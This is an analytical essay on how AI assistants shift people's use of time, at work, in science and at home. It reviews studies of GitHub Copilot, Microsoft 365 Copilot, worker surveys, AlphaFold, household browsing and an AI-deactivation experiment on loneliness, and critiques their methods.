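Practice can make a shift larger. Suppose that after a year of making materials, the teacher is 20% better at it, with or without the assistant, and gets 20% less out of an hour with students because she is out of practice. With s = 2, her week moves from 26.7 hours on materials and 13.3 with students to 30 and 10. If the school then cancels the assistant, she goes back only to 24 and 16, not to the original 20 and 20. This is path dependence, because her past choices have changed how much she can achieve in an hour, and so her week stays different even though what she wants never changed.

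When s is below 1, practice works against the shift. Worksheets take less time, so she first spends more time with students. That makes her better at talking with them, and she then needs less time to achieve the same result.

Assistants also make some tasks possible for the first time. Becker described a similar change in shaving. In the 1920s, shaves were an important part of American barbers' business, but by the 1950s hardly any men paid for them, because safety and electric razors let them shave at home without travelling or queuing. Coyle and colleagues argue that AI, like earlier digital services, is expanding what people can do at home. They note that people increasingly pay for services that households could often provide for themselves.

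Time for a new task has to come from other tasks. Suppose the assistant lets the teacher write to parents in languages she doesn't speak, and she values an hour of this as much as an hour with students. With s = 2, she now spends 20 hours a week on materials, 10 with students and 10 on letters. She spends half as much time with students as she did before she had the assistant, even though talking to them is no slower and matters to her as much as ever. In the model, the new task takes the same proportion of time from every other task. In reality, the letters would probably mostly replace other contact with parents.

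The formula also makes no sense for tasks that people used to live without, unless s is above 1. When s is below 1, it predicts that she will spend nearly all her time on a task as her speed at it approaches zero.

### Learning what the assistant handles well

The model assumes that the teacher knows how much time the assistant saves her on each task. Real users have to find out, and a few bad experiences may stop them from trying. Apple researchers studied this process in a voice assistant before ChatGPT existed. *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants* (Xiu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) uses "feedback effect" to mean a change in users' behaviour caused by their accumulated experience with a system.

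The researchers' first study used data on about 14,000 American smartphone users from two weeks in August 2021. They picked one request per user at random, and human reviewers judged whether the answer was helpful. About 80% of the answers were. The researchers then compared how soon people returned after helpful and unhelpful answers, adjusting for their device, what they asked, when they asked it and how active they had been before.

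One unhelpful answer seems to have made people slightly less likely to return for a short time. The difference peaked at 3.2 percentage points after about a day and had faded after about a week. The study was observational, so people who got unhelpful answers may have differed from others in ways the adjustments missed.

The second study followed 5,000 users for six months after a product launch in late 2021. The researchers counted people as new if they hadn't used the assistant in the first 60 days. They scored each request by how unusual its wording was for its topic. "What is the weather" scored 3.3, while a question about wind speed scored 15.6. The assistant was nearly three times as likely to fail on unusual requests.

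New users' requests scored 30% higher for unusualness than those of existing users in the first month, but the gap gradually narrowed. Some people may have learned to ask for what the assistant could handle, while others gave up. Those who dropped out made more unusual requests than those who stayed (an average score of 10.6, compared with 7.5). The averages don't show how much of the narrowing came from learning and how much from people leaving. Either way, the assistant's success rate could rise without the assistant improving. Xiu and colleagues calculate that if 60% of all users are satisfied and dissatisfied users are 30 percentage points less likely to return, a survey of active users could find that 68% are satisfied.

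Chatbots can do far more than that voice assistant, so their users have more to discover. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) followed 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot for up to six months in 2024. Across all users, simple factual questions fell from 62% of conversations to 49%, while requests to write text rose from 6% to 12%. Most of this change came from newcomers with different habits. Individuals changed very little, so the overall figures don't show that people were learning to use the chatbot for harder things.

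The number of different purposes and topics people brought to the chatbot fell by roughly 10% to 30% between the first and last quarters of their active days. This compares each person with their own earlier use, so people quitting can't explain the drop. People may have learned what the chatbot is good for and stuck to that. But the share of conversations in which they completed their task rose by at most 2%, so they may just have become less curious. In WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT's underlying models, less active users instead broadened their use over time. That comparison is less reliable because WildChat identifies people only by their IP address.

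Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) seems to give more support to the idea that people learn through use. People who had used Claude for longer attempted more valuable tasks and were more likely to succeed. According to PPC Land, the difference in success between people with at least six months' experience and newer users remained after Anthropic controlled for the type of task, the model and the country. But people who signed up early and stayed may have differed from everyone else from the start, and comparing long-time users with newer ones can't separate this from learning. In Hicke and Tomlinson's data, the heaviest users already differed from other users in their first conversations.

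If habits form early, people's first impressions of an assistant may affect how they spend their time long after those impressions are out of date. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied 7,955 WildChat users and found that people settled on a way of phrasing requests within a handful of sessions, though they went on using it for a much wider range of tasks. Phrases from their earliest sessions were 5 to 50 times as likely to recur. But when users switched from GPT-3.5 to the stronger GPT-4, they started to experiment again. These findings are correlations and concern wording more than choice of task, but they suggest that a teacher who gave up on AI-written quizzes after a bad one in 2023 might try again when a new model comes out, and only then start to change how she spends her week.

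## How has AI changed what people do at work and what scientists study?

The best evidence on how AI changes what people do at work concerns two tools, GitHub Copilot and Microsoft 365 Copilot. GitHub Copilot suggests code while a programmer types, and programmers who had access to it did relatively more coding. Microsoft 365 Copilot summarises emails and meetings and drafts documents. Office workers who had it spent less time on email but just as long in meetings.

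These results come from software logs. Surveys cover many more kinds of work, but they depend on people's guesses about how long tasks would have taken without AI.

### More code, less project management

Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI and the Nature of Work*, studied people who maintain open-source software, which anyone can read, use and change. Most of this work happens on GitHub, a platform that records each person's activity. Maintainers write code, but they also manage the project by handling bug reports and requests, reviewing changes that other people propose, and assigning work. Earlier surveys suggest that they spend more time on management and less on coding than they would like.

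GitHub launched Copilot to the general public in June 2022. It was then an autocomplete tool for code, narrower than the assistants people use now. It cost $10 a month but was free for maintainers of the projects that ranked highest on an internal list. GitHub kept the ranking and cut-off secret and didn't tell maintainers that they qualified. Maintainers just inside the cut-off should therefore be much like those just outside it, apart from the free access.

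The full dataset covers 187,489 developers week by week for two years. The main comparison is much smaller because it uses only developers within 100 places of the cut-off. The figures on who took up Copilot come from 4,268 of them.

In the first year, coding made up 43.4% of the logged activity of developers just outside the cut-off, and project management made up 40.2%. For developers just inside it, coding's share was 5.4 percentage points higher (a relative increase of 12.4%) and project management's share was ten points lower (a relative drop of 24.9%). The increase in coding accounts for only about half of the drop in project management, so the share of other activity on the platform must also have risen.

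The shift was largest about nine months after the launch and then faded. Late in the second year, free access increased coding by about 2.5% and reduced project management by 8%. The comparison may have weakened for reasons other than how people responded to Copilot, since GitHub rechecked eligibility after a year and companies could buy Copilot for their staff from February 2023.

Newer developers changed their work the most. Project management fell by 16 points among developers who had been on GitHub for less time than the median, compared with 6.7 points among the rest. This fits Stigler and Becker's expectation that people with fewer old skills to lose adjust more to a lasting change.

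Hoffmann and colleagues propose two mechanisms. One is that developers worked more independently. To change someone else's project on GitHub, a developer normally copies it, edits the copy and asks the owner to accept the result. Developers with free access did this slightly less and uploaded more code directly to projects where they didn't need permission. They also asked for fewer reviews and assigned fewer problems to other people. By the researchers' measure, the number of people each developer worked with fell by 17 from a baseline of 22.

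The other mechanism is exploration. Developers with free access got involved in 44% or 62% more projects that were new to them, depending on the statistical adjustments, and went back to familiar ones less. They also encountered about a fifth more programming languages, which were associated with slightly higher pay on average.

These mechanisms add detail but don't fully explain the shift. Giving a maintainer Copilot doesn't stop strangers from reporting bugs, so it isn't obvious why there should be less to manage. Perhaps maintainers now ask Copilot some of the questions they used to ask each other. They may also have left some management work undone, although they closed reported problems at a higher rate than before.

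In Eastwood's *Generative AI changes how employees spend their time*, Frank Nagle, one of the researchers, points out that people got to do more of what they wanted and less of what they had to, but he worries about a "retreat away from teamwork". Maintainers already preferred coding, so how they spend their time could have changed without any change in their preferences, let alone their values.

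### How much of this to believe

Eastwood's article describes the results as shares of developers' time, but GitHub logs actions, not hours. Someone who writes code twice as fast may upload twice as often in the same amount of time, which would raise coding's share of the log. Developers probably did spend less time on project management, at least in public, because the number of those actions fell as well as their share, and Copilot did little to make reviewing or assigning work faster. Nearly half of Copilot use (45.5%) fell in weeks when the developer did nothing in public projects, so the researchers couldn't see a lot of the relevant work.

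The size of the effect is harder to believe than its direction. About 16% of eligible developers near the cut-off used Copilot during the first year, compared with 10% of the others. Even if all of those 16% had started with an average amount of project management and given it up completely, the average share of project management would have fallen by about 6.5 points, but the measured drop is 10 points.

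The people who took up Copilot may have been doing an unusual amount of managing beforehand, or developers on the two sides of the cut-off may have differed in some way that the researchers' checks missed. The reported margins of error also look too narrow, because they seem to treat each week of the same person's activity as independent evidence. Two other statistical methods gave a shift in the same direction, which is some support for the finding, but I wouldn't rely on the 24.9% figure, and I trust the 79% fall in collaborators even less.

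### Less email, the same meetings

Microsoft's trial used random assignment, which avoids the problem of comparing people on either side of a cut-off. Large firms could at first buy only a few hundred Microsoft 365 Copilot licences each, so they gave some out by lottery among volunteers and other suitable staff. Microsoft's researchers then tracked everyone's use of email, meetings and documents for about six months, without seeing the content.

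*Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 6,000 workers at 56 firms. The average worker without a Copilot licence spent 2.8 hours a week reading email. Workers with a licence spent 12 minutes less, and those who used Copilot regularly spent about half an hour less. Time in meetings didn't change significantly.

A later paper covers 7,137 workers at 66 firms and finds a much larger effect on email. These are the results of Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, in hours a week:

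| Activity | Before the trial | Change for everyone offered Copilot | Change for regular users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 11.7 | −1.3 | −3.6 |
| Email outside working hours | 2.2 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| Blocks of at least 30 minutes without email | 26.2 | +1.4 | +4.0 |
| Video meetings | 5.2 | +0.1 (not significant) | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Working in Word | 1.6 | +0.1 (not significant) | +0.2 (not significant) |

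"Regular users" here are people who used Copilot in at least half the weeks. The Word figures cover only people who already used Word regularly.

The estimates of half an hour and 3.6 hours saved on email measure different things. The half-hour estimate counts only time spent reading, while the 3.6-hour estimate counts whole email sessions, which end once someone has gone 15 minutes without opening a message. A person who opens an email every ten minutes all morning is therefore counted as doing email all morning. If Copilot helps that person clear the inbox in two sittings, measured email time can fall by hours even though reading time falls by minutes. Having fewer interruptions is a benefit, but it doesn't give people 3.6 hours of spare time.

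The logs also don't record what people did with the time. They replied to about as many email conversations as before and completed about as many documents. During a block without email, someone might have been thinking carefully, taking a break or working in a non-Microsoft program.

The result for meetings is more surprising, because workers used Copilot in meetings more than anywhere else. Dillon and colleagues offer two explanations. First, if Copilot makes meetings more useful, teams may move more work into them, which could cancel out any time saved. Second, workers can change how they handle their inbox on their own, but shortening a weekly meeting takes everyone's agreement, and most of their colleagues didn't have Copilot.

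The researchers favour the coordination explanation. People with Copilot were slightly more likely to arrive late to meetings or leave early, which they can do without asking anyone, while their time in recurring meetings stayed the same. But workers with more Copilot users around them didn't change their meetings any more than others did. This is a weak test, because even in the half of the sample with more Copilot users around them, only 37% of close colleagues had a licence on average. The earlier paper by Dillon and colleagues also gives the demand explanation some support, because it found that meeting time rose significantly in about as many firms as it fell.

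Another, simpler reason may be that a meeting, like the teacher's talk with her student, still takes just as long for everyone who stays in it. Copilot may therefore improve meetings without saving attendees much time.

### Why coding grew and email shrank

In an interview for GitHub's *Inside the research*, Manuel Hoffmann predicts that people will do more of whatever AI makes easier. His prediction fits coding but not email, where people read fewer messages and sent about the same number of replies.

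The difference is probably due to how much more coding or email people want to do. A maintainer can always add a feature, fix another bug or start a new project, and most of them enjoy it, so faster coding leads to much more code. Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that the elasticity of substitution between coding and project management is above 1. With email, other people largely decide how much arrives, and once someone has answered it, they have little reason to write more, so they spend any time saved on other things.

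Who chooses a person's work also matters. Maintainers of open-source projects choose much of their own, whereas most of the office workers in Microsoft's trial had managers and colleagues who expected certain work from them. But Hoffmann and colleagues found broadly similar effects among developers who contributed from a company email address, so having an employer doesn't seem to prevent the shift.

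The two studies' results differ less than they seem to, because one study counts actions and the other counts hours. Developers may have uploaded more code in the same number of hours or fewer. Together, the studies support the view that help with one task can change how people divide their work, and that the direction of the change depends on the task.

Microsoft owns GitHub, and its employees took part in both studies, so replications by outside researchers would be useful. However, a company trying to promote its product is unlikely to have chosen to report that meetings did not change.

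### What workers say about their time

Surveys can cover work that isn't recorded in GitHub or Outlook. For *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026) surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025. They asked the workers how AI had changed the time needed for each of their main tasks, and how much they now produced, counting their output before AI as 100.

Workers who had used AI in the previous week reported that it cut their working time by 3.8% on average, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. Across all workers, including those who didn't use AI, the reduction was 1.4%. About half of the users reported almost no change, while a small group reported savings above 20%.

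The savings varied across each person's tasks as well as between people. A single task typically accounted for about 70% of the time a user saved. The largest reductions were in problem-solving and data analysis (11.8%), followed by developing educational materials (9.8%). A few tasks took longer, mainly ones that involved physical coordination or customer complaints. The teacher in the running example, whose assistant halves the time she needs for a worksheet, is therefore an extreme case by the standards of 2025. We can't tell from the Korean teachers' answers whether they went on to make more materials, as she did.

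People who saved more time didn't produce more. The correlation between time saved and output was 0.008, effectively zero. Suh and Oh conclude that workers spent most of the saved time on leisure at work, such as longer breaks. People who saved more time were also more satisfied with their jobs, even after accounting for changes in output.

This may well be right, but the numbers only partly support it. The share of work time that users spent on leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points, which is about half an hour in a 40-hour week, or a third of the reported saving. The near-zero correlation is also weak evidence, because both quantities are guesses, and errors in guesses tend to hide any relationship between them. More than a third of users reported producing less than before AI, often because they weren't used to it yet.

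The share of time people spent on work they found fulfilling rose in some occupations and fell in others. An assistant can take over drudgery, but it can also take over tasks that someone liked.

American surveys are more recent but give less detail about how workers' use of time changed. According to Gallup, 52% of US workers now use AI in their jobs, most often for writing and editing (51% of users) and for search or research (49%). Kemp (2026), in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, reports that frequent users say they spend less time on these same activities, while most see no change in collaboration or mental effort.

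The answer about collaboration is consistent with Microsoft's logs, which show no change in meetings. It is hard to reconcile with the sharp drop in collaboration that Hoffmann and colleagues found among open-source developers, but those developers, unlike most workers, can drop a collaborator without leaving their job. Workers might also be asking colleagues fewer small questions without noticing.

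A small share of workers gets most of the time savings from AI. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026 for *AI and Time at Work*. Among the workers surveyed, 55% didn't use AI regularly, while the 9% who said it saved them eight or more hours a week accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. Someone who gains a full working day each week has far more scope to rearrange their life than the average saving suggests. Savings also rose steeply with education, income and seniority, so large changes in what people do are probably concentrated among those who already had more control over their work.

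### Work that would otherwise not have happened

People often use AI to do work they wouldn't have done without it, but asking how much time AI saves assumes that the work would have been the same. The National CIO Review's *Workplace AI Growth Continues Despite Limited System Change* reports on a survey by the research group Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos. Of the people surveyed who use AI at work, 21% said it had led them to take on tasks they wouldn't otherwise have done, and 27% said it had replaced some of the tasks they used to do themselves.

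In 2025, Anthropic asked its own engineers and researchers how much of their work with Claude they wouldn't have done without it. They estimated 27%, including nice-to-have dashboards and experiments that weren't worth doing by hand. These are guesses by people who build the product and are unusually good at using it, so the figure is probably too high for other workplaces. Some also said they now asked Claude questions they would once have asked a coworker, much as Hoffmann and colleagues suspect open-source developers do.

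Activity logs give mixed evidence on whether AI leads people to take on new work. Developers who got free access to GitHub Copilot tried new projects and languages, which looks like work they had previously found too much effort to start. In Microsoft's trial, an earlier analysis found that workers with a licence started about 5% more Word documents, but a later one found no significant increase in the number they completed. The difference may be that programmers can start something new on their own, whereas a new office report usually needs someone who wants to read it.

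New tasks that people take on with AI can change their mix of work more than the time AI saves them. An engineer who builds a dashboard in 2 hours instead of 20 may report saving 18 hours. But if she would never have built it without AI, she has saved no time and has spent 2 hours that would have gone to something else.

### What scientists study

Scientists choose their topics partly by what they can finish, so a tool that makes some questions easier to answer could change what a whole field studies. The largest study of this is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, which Hao, Xu and colleagues published in Nature in January 2026. They used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million natural science papers applied AI methods.

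Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received almost five times as many citations. But the range of topics in AI-assisted research was 4.63% narrower. Later papers building on the same piece of AI-assisted research also cited each other 22% less often. Hao and colleagues think AI draws researchers towards areas that already have plenty of data.

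The papers in this study go back decades and typically use a model that a research team trained for one job, such as classifying cells in microscope images. Most of the tools aren't assistants, so the study provides evidence about whether uneven help can redirect science, but little about what happens when a scientist starts to use ChatGPT.

The scientists also chose to adopt AI, and those with ambition, money and good students may both adopt new methods early and publish a lot. Their topics could also have led them to AI, because someone who already works in a field full of data has more reason to learn machine learning. And a narrower range of topics among AI papers doesn't by itself mean that science as a whole has narrowed. The total range would shrink only if scientists gave up other topics to write the AI papers, rather than adding them to existing research.

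AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks, seems to have had the opposite effect. Finding a shape in the laboratory can take months or years, but DeepMind released predictions for about 200 million proteins for free. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein (2026) find that basic research then moved towards proteins that scientists had studied less.

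This makes sense if people respond to how much a tool changes their options. Biologists often already had a structure from laboratory work for a famous protein, so a prediction added little. For a neglected protein, a prediction gave them a reasonable starting point where they had nothing before. AlphaFold also became available to everyone, so the result is less likely to be explained by unusual scientists choosing to adopt it.

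The two findings are compatible. A team that trains its own model needs data on its topic, which gives it a reason to stay with topics where data is plentiful. AlphaFold's developers had already trained it on known structures, so biologists could apply it to proteins that nobody had examined. General-purpose assistants are more like AlphaFold, because a scientist doesn't need a dataset to start asking questions. But they were trained on much more text about popular topics than obscure ones. It isn't clear which of these matters more, and neither study can settle it.

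### Problems with checkable answers

Wei Dai expects AI to speed up work on problems with checkable answers more than work on philosophical ones. A developer can train a system to write proofs or code by rewarding it whenever a proof checker accepts the proof or the program passes its tests. Nobody has a comparable test for whether we owe anything to people who don't exist yet, so it is harder to train an AI to answer such questions well and harder to tell whether it has. Such uneven progress would add to the danger Dai saw in new powers arriving faster than moral thinking can adapt.

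Good evidence supports the first step, that assistants are better where answers can be checked. Part of that evidence is their mediocre record as judges of AI safety proposals. But judging proposals isn't philosophy, and philosophers have no agreed way to score work in their field. If the argument is right, one will be hard to find, so this part of the argument is difficult to test.

Whether people will move their own effort towards checkable problems is a separate question, and the workplace studies give no general answer. Developers moved from managing people towards writing code, which fits Dai's concern fairly well. Office workers got through their email faster, but nobody knows whether they used the time to reflect. AlphaFold drew biologists to neglected questions, though still ones that an experiment could answer.

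Effort could even move towards philosophy. If new technology makes philosophical questions more urgent, technical and philosophical progress are hard to substitute for each other, and faster technical work should free people to do philosophy. Suppose 100 researchers are split evenly between technical and philosophical problems and work equally fast, and AI then makes the technical half ten times as productive. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the formula for the teacher's week gives 24 researchers on technical problems and 76 on philosophical ones. Technical output rises almost fivefold, and philosophical output rises by about half.

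So Dai's gap can widen even if people respond sensibly and spend more of their time on philosophy. It would widen less if assistants also sped up philosophical work. They can already help with parts of it, such as finding objections or checking whether a conclusion follows from its premises. How much this helps is unknown. None of these studies measured philosophers' time or output, and counting papers would be a poor substitute, because an assistant can make a philosophy paper much quicker to write without making it more likely to be right.

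## How has AI changed time at home and with other people?

Households that started using ChatGPT seem to have shifted their browsing towards leisure websites, according to a study of Americans' home computers. In an experiment, ChatGPT users who gave up AI assistants for two weeks saw more people and felt slightly less lonely. Both results are probably right about the direction of change, but the browsing study is much too imprecise to show how large the shift was or where the time came from.

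### More leisure on the home computer

Blank and colleagues used records from Comscore, which gives households small rewards for letting it track their browsing. The records cover home computers in over 200,000 American households from 2021 to 2024, although the main comparison uses only 42,886 households. They used a language model to sort websites by purpose. "Productive" covers chores, study, shopping and job hunting, so Google and Amazon count as productive. Facebook and Twitch count as leisure, and YouTube counts as mixed.

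The researchers used each household's browsing in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, to calculate its "exposure", the share of browsing time spent on sites such as Wikipedia or the study site Quizlet, where ChatGPT could help with at least four of the five main activities. A simple comparison of households with and without ChatGPT would be misleading, because someone who loses their job, for example, may start using ChatGPT to write cover letters and also spend more time on job sites, without one causing the other.

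Among households of similar age and income in the same area, those with more exposure were more likely to start using ChatGPT later. If exposure affected later browsing only by leading people to use ChatGPT, the changes in these households' browsing between 2022 and 2024 show ChatGPT's effect on browsing.

The differences in the raw comparison are small. A household with one standard deviation more exposure was 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT by the end of 2024. Its leisure browsing grew about 4% more than other households' and its total browsing about 3% more, but its productive browsing didn't differ.

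The researchers attribute the whole 4% to the extra 2.5 households in every hundred that adopted ChatGPT. For so few households to produce that average increase, their leisure browsing must have risen by 151 log points (a factor of e^1.51, or about 4.5). By the same method, their total browsing rose to 3.5 times what it would have been.

This step also multiplies any error by 40. If exposed households would have increased their leisure browsing by 1% anyway, for an unrelated reason, the estimate would be 40 log points too high. For example, many of the most exposed sites are for schoolwork, and a pupil who was busy in 2021 may have had more free time in 2024. Blank and colleagues adjusted for the kinds of sites each household visited and found no sign that exposed households were already diverging in the year before ChatGPT came out. These checks make an unrelated cause less likely but don't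 rule it out.

Phones cause a similar problem because the records miss people who use ChatGPT only on their phones. If exposure led some of these people to adopt ChatGPT, the researchers divided the extra leisure among too few adopters and overestimated ChatGPT's effect on each one.

Even if the method is sound, the margin of error for leisure browsing runs from about 1.1 to 18 times. The estimates also fit together badly. Non-adult leisure sites took up only about an eighth of browsing time in 2021, so multiplying that time by 4.5 would raise an average household's total browsing by about half, far less than the estimated 3.5 times. ChatGPT's own site accounted for only 2% or 3% of browsing time in households that had ever used it.

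The direction is easier to believe, because the increase came mostly in 2024, when ChatGPT use on home computers rose sharply. In the half-hours when people opened ChatGPT, productive sites made up 80% of their browsing and leisure sites only 8%, so they seem to use it mainly for chores and study. The extra leisure therefore probably did not come from using ChatGPT for fun.

### How extra leisure became an efficiency gain

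Blank and colleagues then estimate how much faster ChatGPT makes household tasks, but they never observe anyone doing these tasks. Their model is similar to the one for the teacher's week. It assumes that people spend less time on a task that has become faster unless they want a lot more of what it produces.

The model requires an estimate of how browsing normally changes when people spend more time online. The researchers based this estimate on the effect of rain, which keeps people indoors. When rain raised total browsing by 1%, leisure browsing rose by 1.37% and productive browsing by 0.93%, so productive browsing normally grows about 0.68 times as fast as leisure browsing.

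Leisure browsing grew by 151 log points among adopters, so productive browsing should have grown by about 102, but it grew by 1. The model attributes the 101-point gap to ChatGPT making productive tasks 176% more efficient. The lower end of the published range, 76%, comes from assuming that ChatGPT also made leisure more efficient, by half as much as it did productive tasks.

In the model, this range is the factor by which people cut the time they spend on such tasks, other things being equal. SIEPR's *AI’s big productivity boost?*, an article from the Stanford institute where Blank works, mistakenly presents it as how much more efficiently people perform them. Making tasks E times as efficient divides the time spent on them by E^(1−η), where η plays the role that s played for the teacher. At the researchers' preferred setting, η is about 0.84, so E^0.16, the divisor, has to equal 2.76, and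 E is about 500. The lower end of the range gives an E of about 30.

Taken literally, the model implies that ChatGPT made household tasks 30 to 500 times as efficient. Blank and colleagues call their figure "scaled" in the calculations, but they compare it directly with gains of 25% to 56% in workplace experiments. The result is absurd, probably because the leisure estimate is inflated and the model can explain it only through efficiency. ChatGPT may well save people a lot of time finding out how to fix a tap, but we can't use this calculation to estimate how much.

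### Was the time freed?

The study attributes the extra leisure to time saved when ChatGPT sped up productive tasks. But it also estimates that productive browsing didn't fall. If a household spends five hours a week on such tasks with or without ChatGPT, it may get more done in those hours, but it doesn't save any of that time for games.

The extra leisure time must then have come from somewhere else. Mixed sites can't explain it, because time on them fell by only about a quarter, which wasn't statistically significant. People might have moved some of their leisure from a phone or television to a computer, which wouldn't have increased the total. ChatGPT might have freed time by shortening chores away from the computer, for instance by saving someone a trip to the shops. Or people might have slept less, worked less or seen less of each other. Browsing records from home computers can't distinguish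 between these possibilities.

It is also possible that productive browsing fell but the study couldn't detect it. The margin of error around "no change" runs from a drop of about 60% to a near tripling.

An earlier draft, from November 2025, did report a fall. Its abstract said that adopting ChatGPT reduced households' productive activities and increased their leisure. In that version Blank and colleagues measured exposure from July 2021 to June 2022 and followed households month by month, whereas the March 2026 version compares 2024 directly with 2022. These are the two versions' estimates of the effect of adopting ChatGPT by 2024:

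| | November 2025 draft | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Total browsing | down by two thirds (not significant) | 3.5 times as much |
| Leisure browsing | 8 times as much | 4.5 times as much |
| Leisure sites' share of browsing | +30 points | +31 points |
| Search engines' share | +34 points | −18 points |
| Education sites' share | −59 points | +5 points (not significant) |
| Game sites' share | −6 points (not significant) | +10 points |

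Leisure's share of browsing rose by nearly the same amount in both versions, which is some reason to trust that result. Few other results held when the method changed, and the effect on search engines reversed. Education's share could fall by 59 points only in households that had spent well over half their browsing time on education sites. Together, the two versions support the claim that adopters spent a larger share of their computer time on leisure, but not any particular claim about what leisure replaced.

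In SIEPR's article, Blank offers an optimistic reading, in which AI helps people through tedious tasks, and a pessimistic one, in which they don't use the spare time to learn new skills. Both readings assume that people had spare time. The study doesn't support the article's claim that they spent it on Instagram, Netflix and friends. It had no data on time with friends, and of social media, entertainment and game sites, only game sites gained a significantly larger share of browsing.

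Nor does the extra leisure show that people came to care more about leisure, because the model explains it with tastes held fixed.

### Searches and websites

If assistants replace other sources of information, people should visit those sources less, and several studies cited by Blank and colleagues found that they do. Padilla and colleagues found that after people adopted language models, they made fewer Google searches for information but about as many for sites they already had in mind. They also made fewer visits to education sites and to Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. Lyu and colleagues found that Wikipedia articles lost more readers if they resembled what a chatbot would write. The losses are concentrated where an assistant can give the whole answer itself, as we would expect if assistants help more with some tasks than others.

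By contrast, *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) found that people visited more distinct websites in the weeks after they started using a chatbot regularly. The study used Comscore data on 4,394 people who started between August 2023 and January 2024. Their searches rose briefly and then declined, though the estimates are too noisy to say by how much.

The increase in websites visited is weak evidence that chatbots encourage people to explore. As Gholami and colleagues acknowledge, people may start using a chatbot just when they face a large task, such as planning a move, that would have sent them to many websites anyway. The November draft of the household study had the same problem. In a simple comparison, ChatGPT users spent a growing share of their time on sites that ChatGPT could replace, but the researchers found a decline when they used exposure to predict who would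 adopt it.

Gholami and colleagues also tracked 308 people in more detail from May 2025. Only about 8% of chatbot users' browsing sessions included a chatbot, and most of those included a search engine too, so chatbots were still mostly an addition to search then. When people switched between the two and didn't go back, 60% of the time they had moved from the search engine to the chatbot. Assistants now have many more users and can do more, so these figures probably understate how much searching they replace today.

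Programmers who visit Stack Overflow less also ask other people fewer questions. When a programmer posts a question there, a stranger answers it and others can find the answer years later, but nobody else takes part when she asks an assistant.

### Two weeks without an assistant

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary use of AI assistants displaces contact with people. They ran a deactivation experiment, which takes a technology away from people who already use it. Between May and July 2026, they randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 assistant sites and checked participants' ChatGPT history, which includes messages from their other devices.

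Few of them used ChatGPT for companionship. Productivity was the most frequent purpose for 84% of them, and relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in the conversations the researchers collected.

The table gives the difference between the two-week group and the one-day group, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Loneliness during the experiment | −0.10 |
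| Loneliness two weeks after it ended | −0.16 |
| Frequency of in-person contact | +0.18 |
| Social support | +0.10 |
| Daily social interactions | +0.15 |
| Daily time spent socialising | +0.13 (not significant) |
| Daily time spent working | −0.05 (not significant) |

The effect on loneliness is small. A randomly chosen person without an assistant would be less lonely than a randomly chosen person with one about 53% of the time. Zhao and colleagues found no significant change in people's mood or broader well-being.

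The paper's abstract reports that people spent more time socialising. The average difference over the two weeks could have been due to chance, but the difference grew significantly from day to day. One possible reason is that people need a few days to notice that they could ask a friend instead, or to arrange to meet one.

Working time didn't detectably change, but the margin of error includes a drop of up to about 0.2 standard deviations, twice the size of the loneliness effect. Hours also don't measure output, and someone who works the usual eight hours without an assistant may get less done.

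These results call for caution, partly because people reported their own loneliness and social contact and knew how long they had given up AI. Someone who has just spent two weeks without ChatGPT may expect to have been more sociable and answer accordingly. Asking the comparison group to abstain for a day reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The two-week group also earned an $80 bonus for abstaining, compared with $5.71 for the one-day group. Only people willing to stop for $40 a week could take part, so the study left out those who depend on assistants the most.

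The one-day group also had more dropouts than the two-week group by the end of the experiment (26% versus 14%), perhaps because its members had less money at stake. An analysis that gave more weight to people resembling the dropouts produced similar results. Two weeks later, 442 of the original 625 participants answered the follow-up. The effect on loneliness was larger then, but it was measured in a somewhat different set of people, so it doesn't show that the benefit grew.

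It isn't clear why the effect lasted. People in the two-week group said they were still using AI less than the others, which could explain it, but the usage records some of them shared show no significant difference between the groups.

### Asking people instead

Zhao and colleagues suggest that assistants replace people who would otherwise have helped. Even a task that isn't social, such as deciding what to cook or which phone to buy, gives someone a reason to talk to a relative or colleague, and the conversation may move on to other things.

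The answers people gave at the end offer some support for this. Only 7.7% of the answers from the two-week group (roughly 20 people) mentioned turning to people for something they would otherwise have asked an AI, such as asking family for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues. A larger share (18.8%) described seeking more interaction in general, and 9.2% mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions because they spent less time on their devices. About as many people noticed little or no change in their social lives (42.3%) as noticed an improvement (41.5%).

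An exploratory statistical analysis suggests that people later felt less lonely partly because they socialised more, and enjoyed it more, in the first week. The causation could also partly run the other way, since people who feel less lonely may find company easier to enjoy.

Loneliness fell more among people with older ChatGPT accounts. Zhao and colleagues think an assistant may become part of people's routines over time, so that giving it up changes more of their day. This would be a case of path dependence, although people who signed up early may differ from later users in other ways.

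People who spent more time on ChatGPT each day didn't benefit more from stopping. If assistants mainly make people lonelier by answering questions that other people would have answered, the heaviest users should have benefited the most. But minutes may be a poor measure of how often someone asks ChatGPT instead of a person, because someone can spend an hour on one spreadsheet or ask ten quick questions in five minutes.

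The speed of the change suggests that many of these people still liked asking others for help. They had probably been using the assistant because it was easier, like the teacher who drifts back to her old timetable when she loses her assistant. This experiment didn't test whether some people come to prefer an AI even when a person is just as easy to reach.

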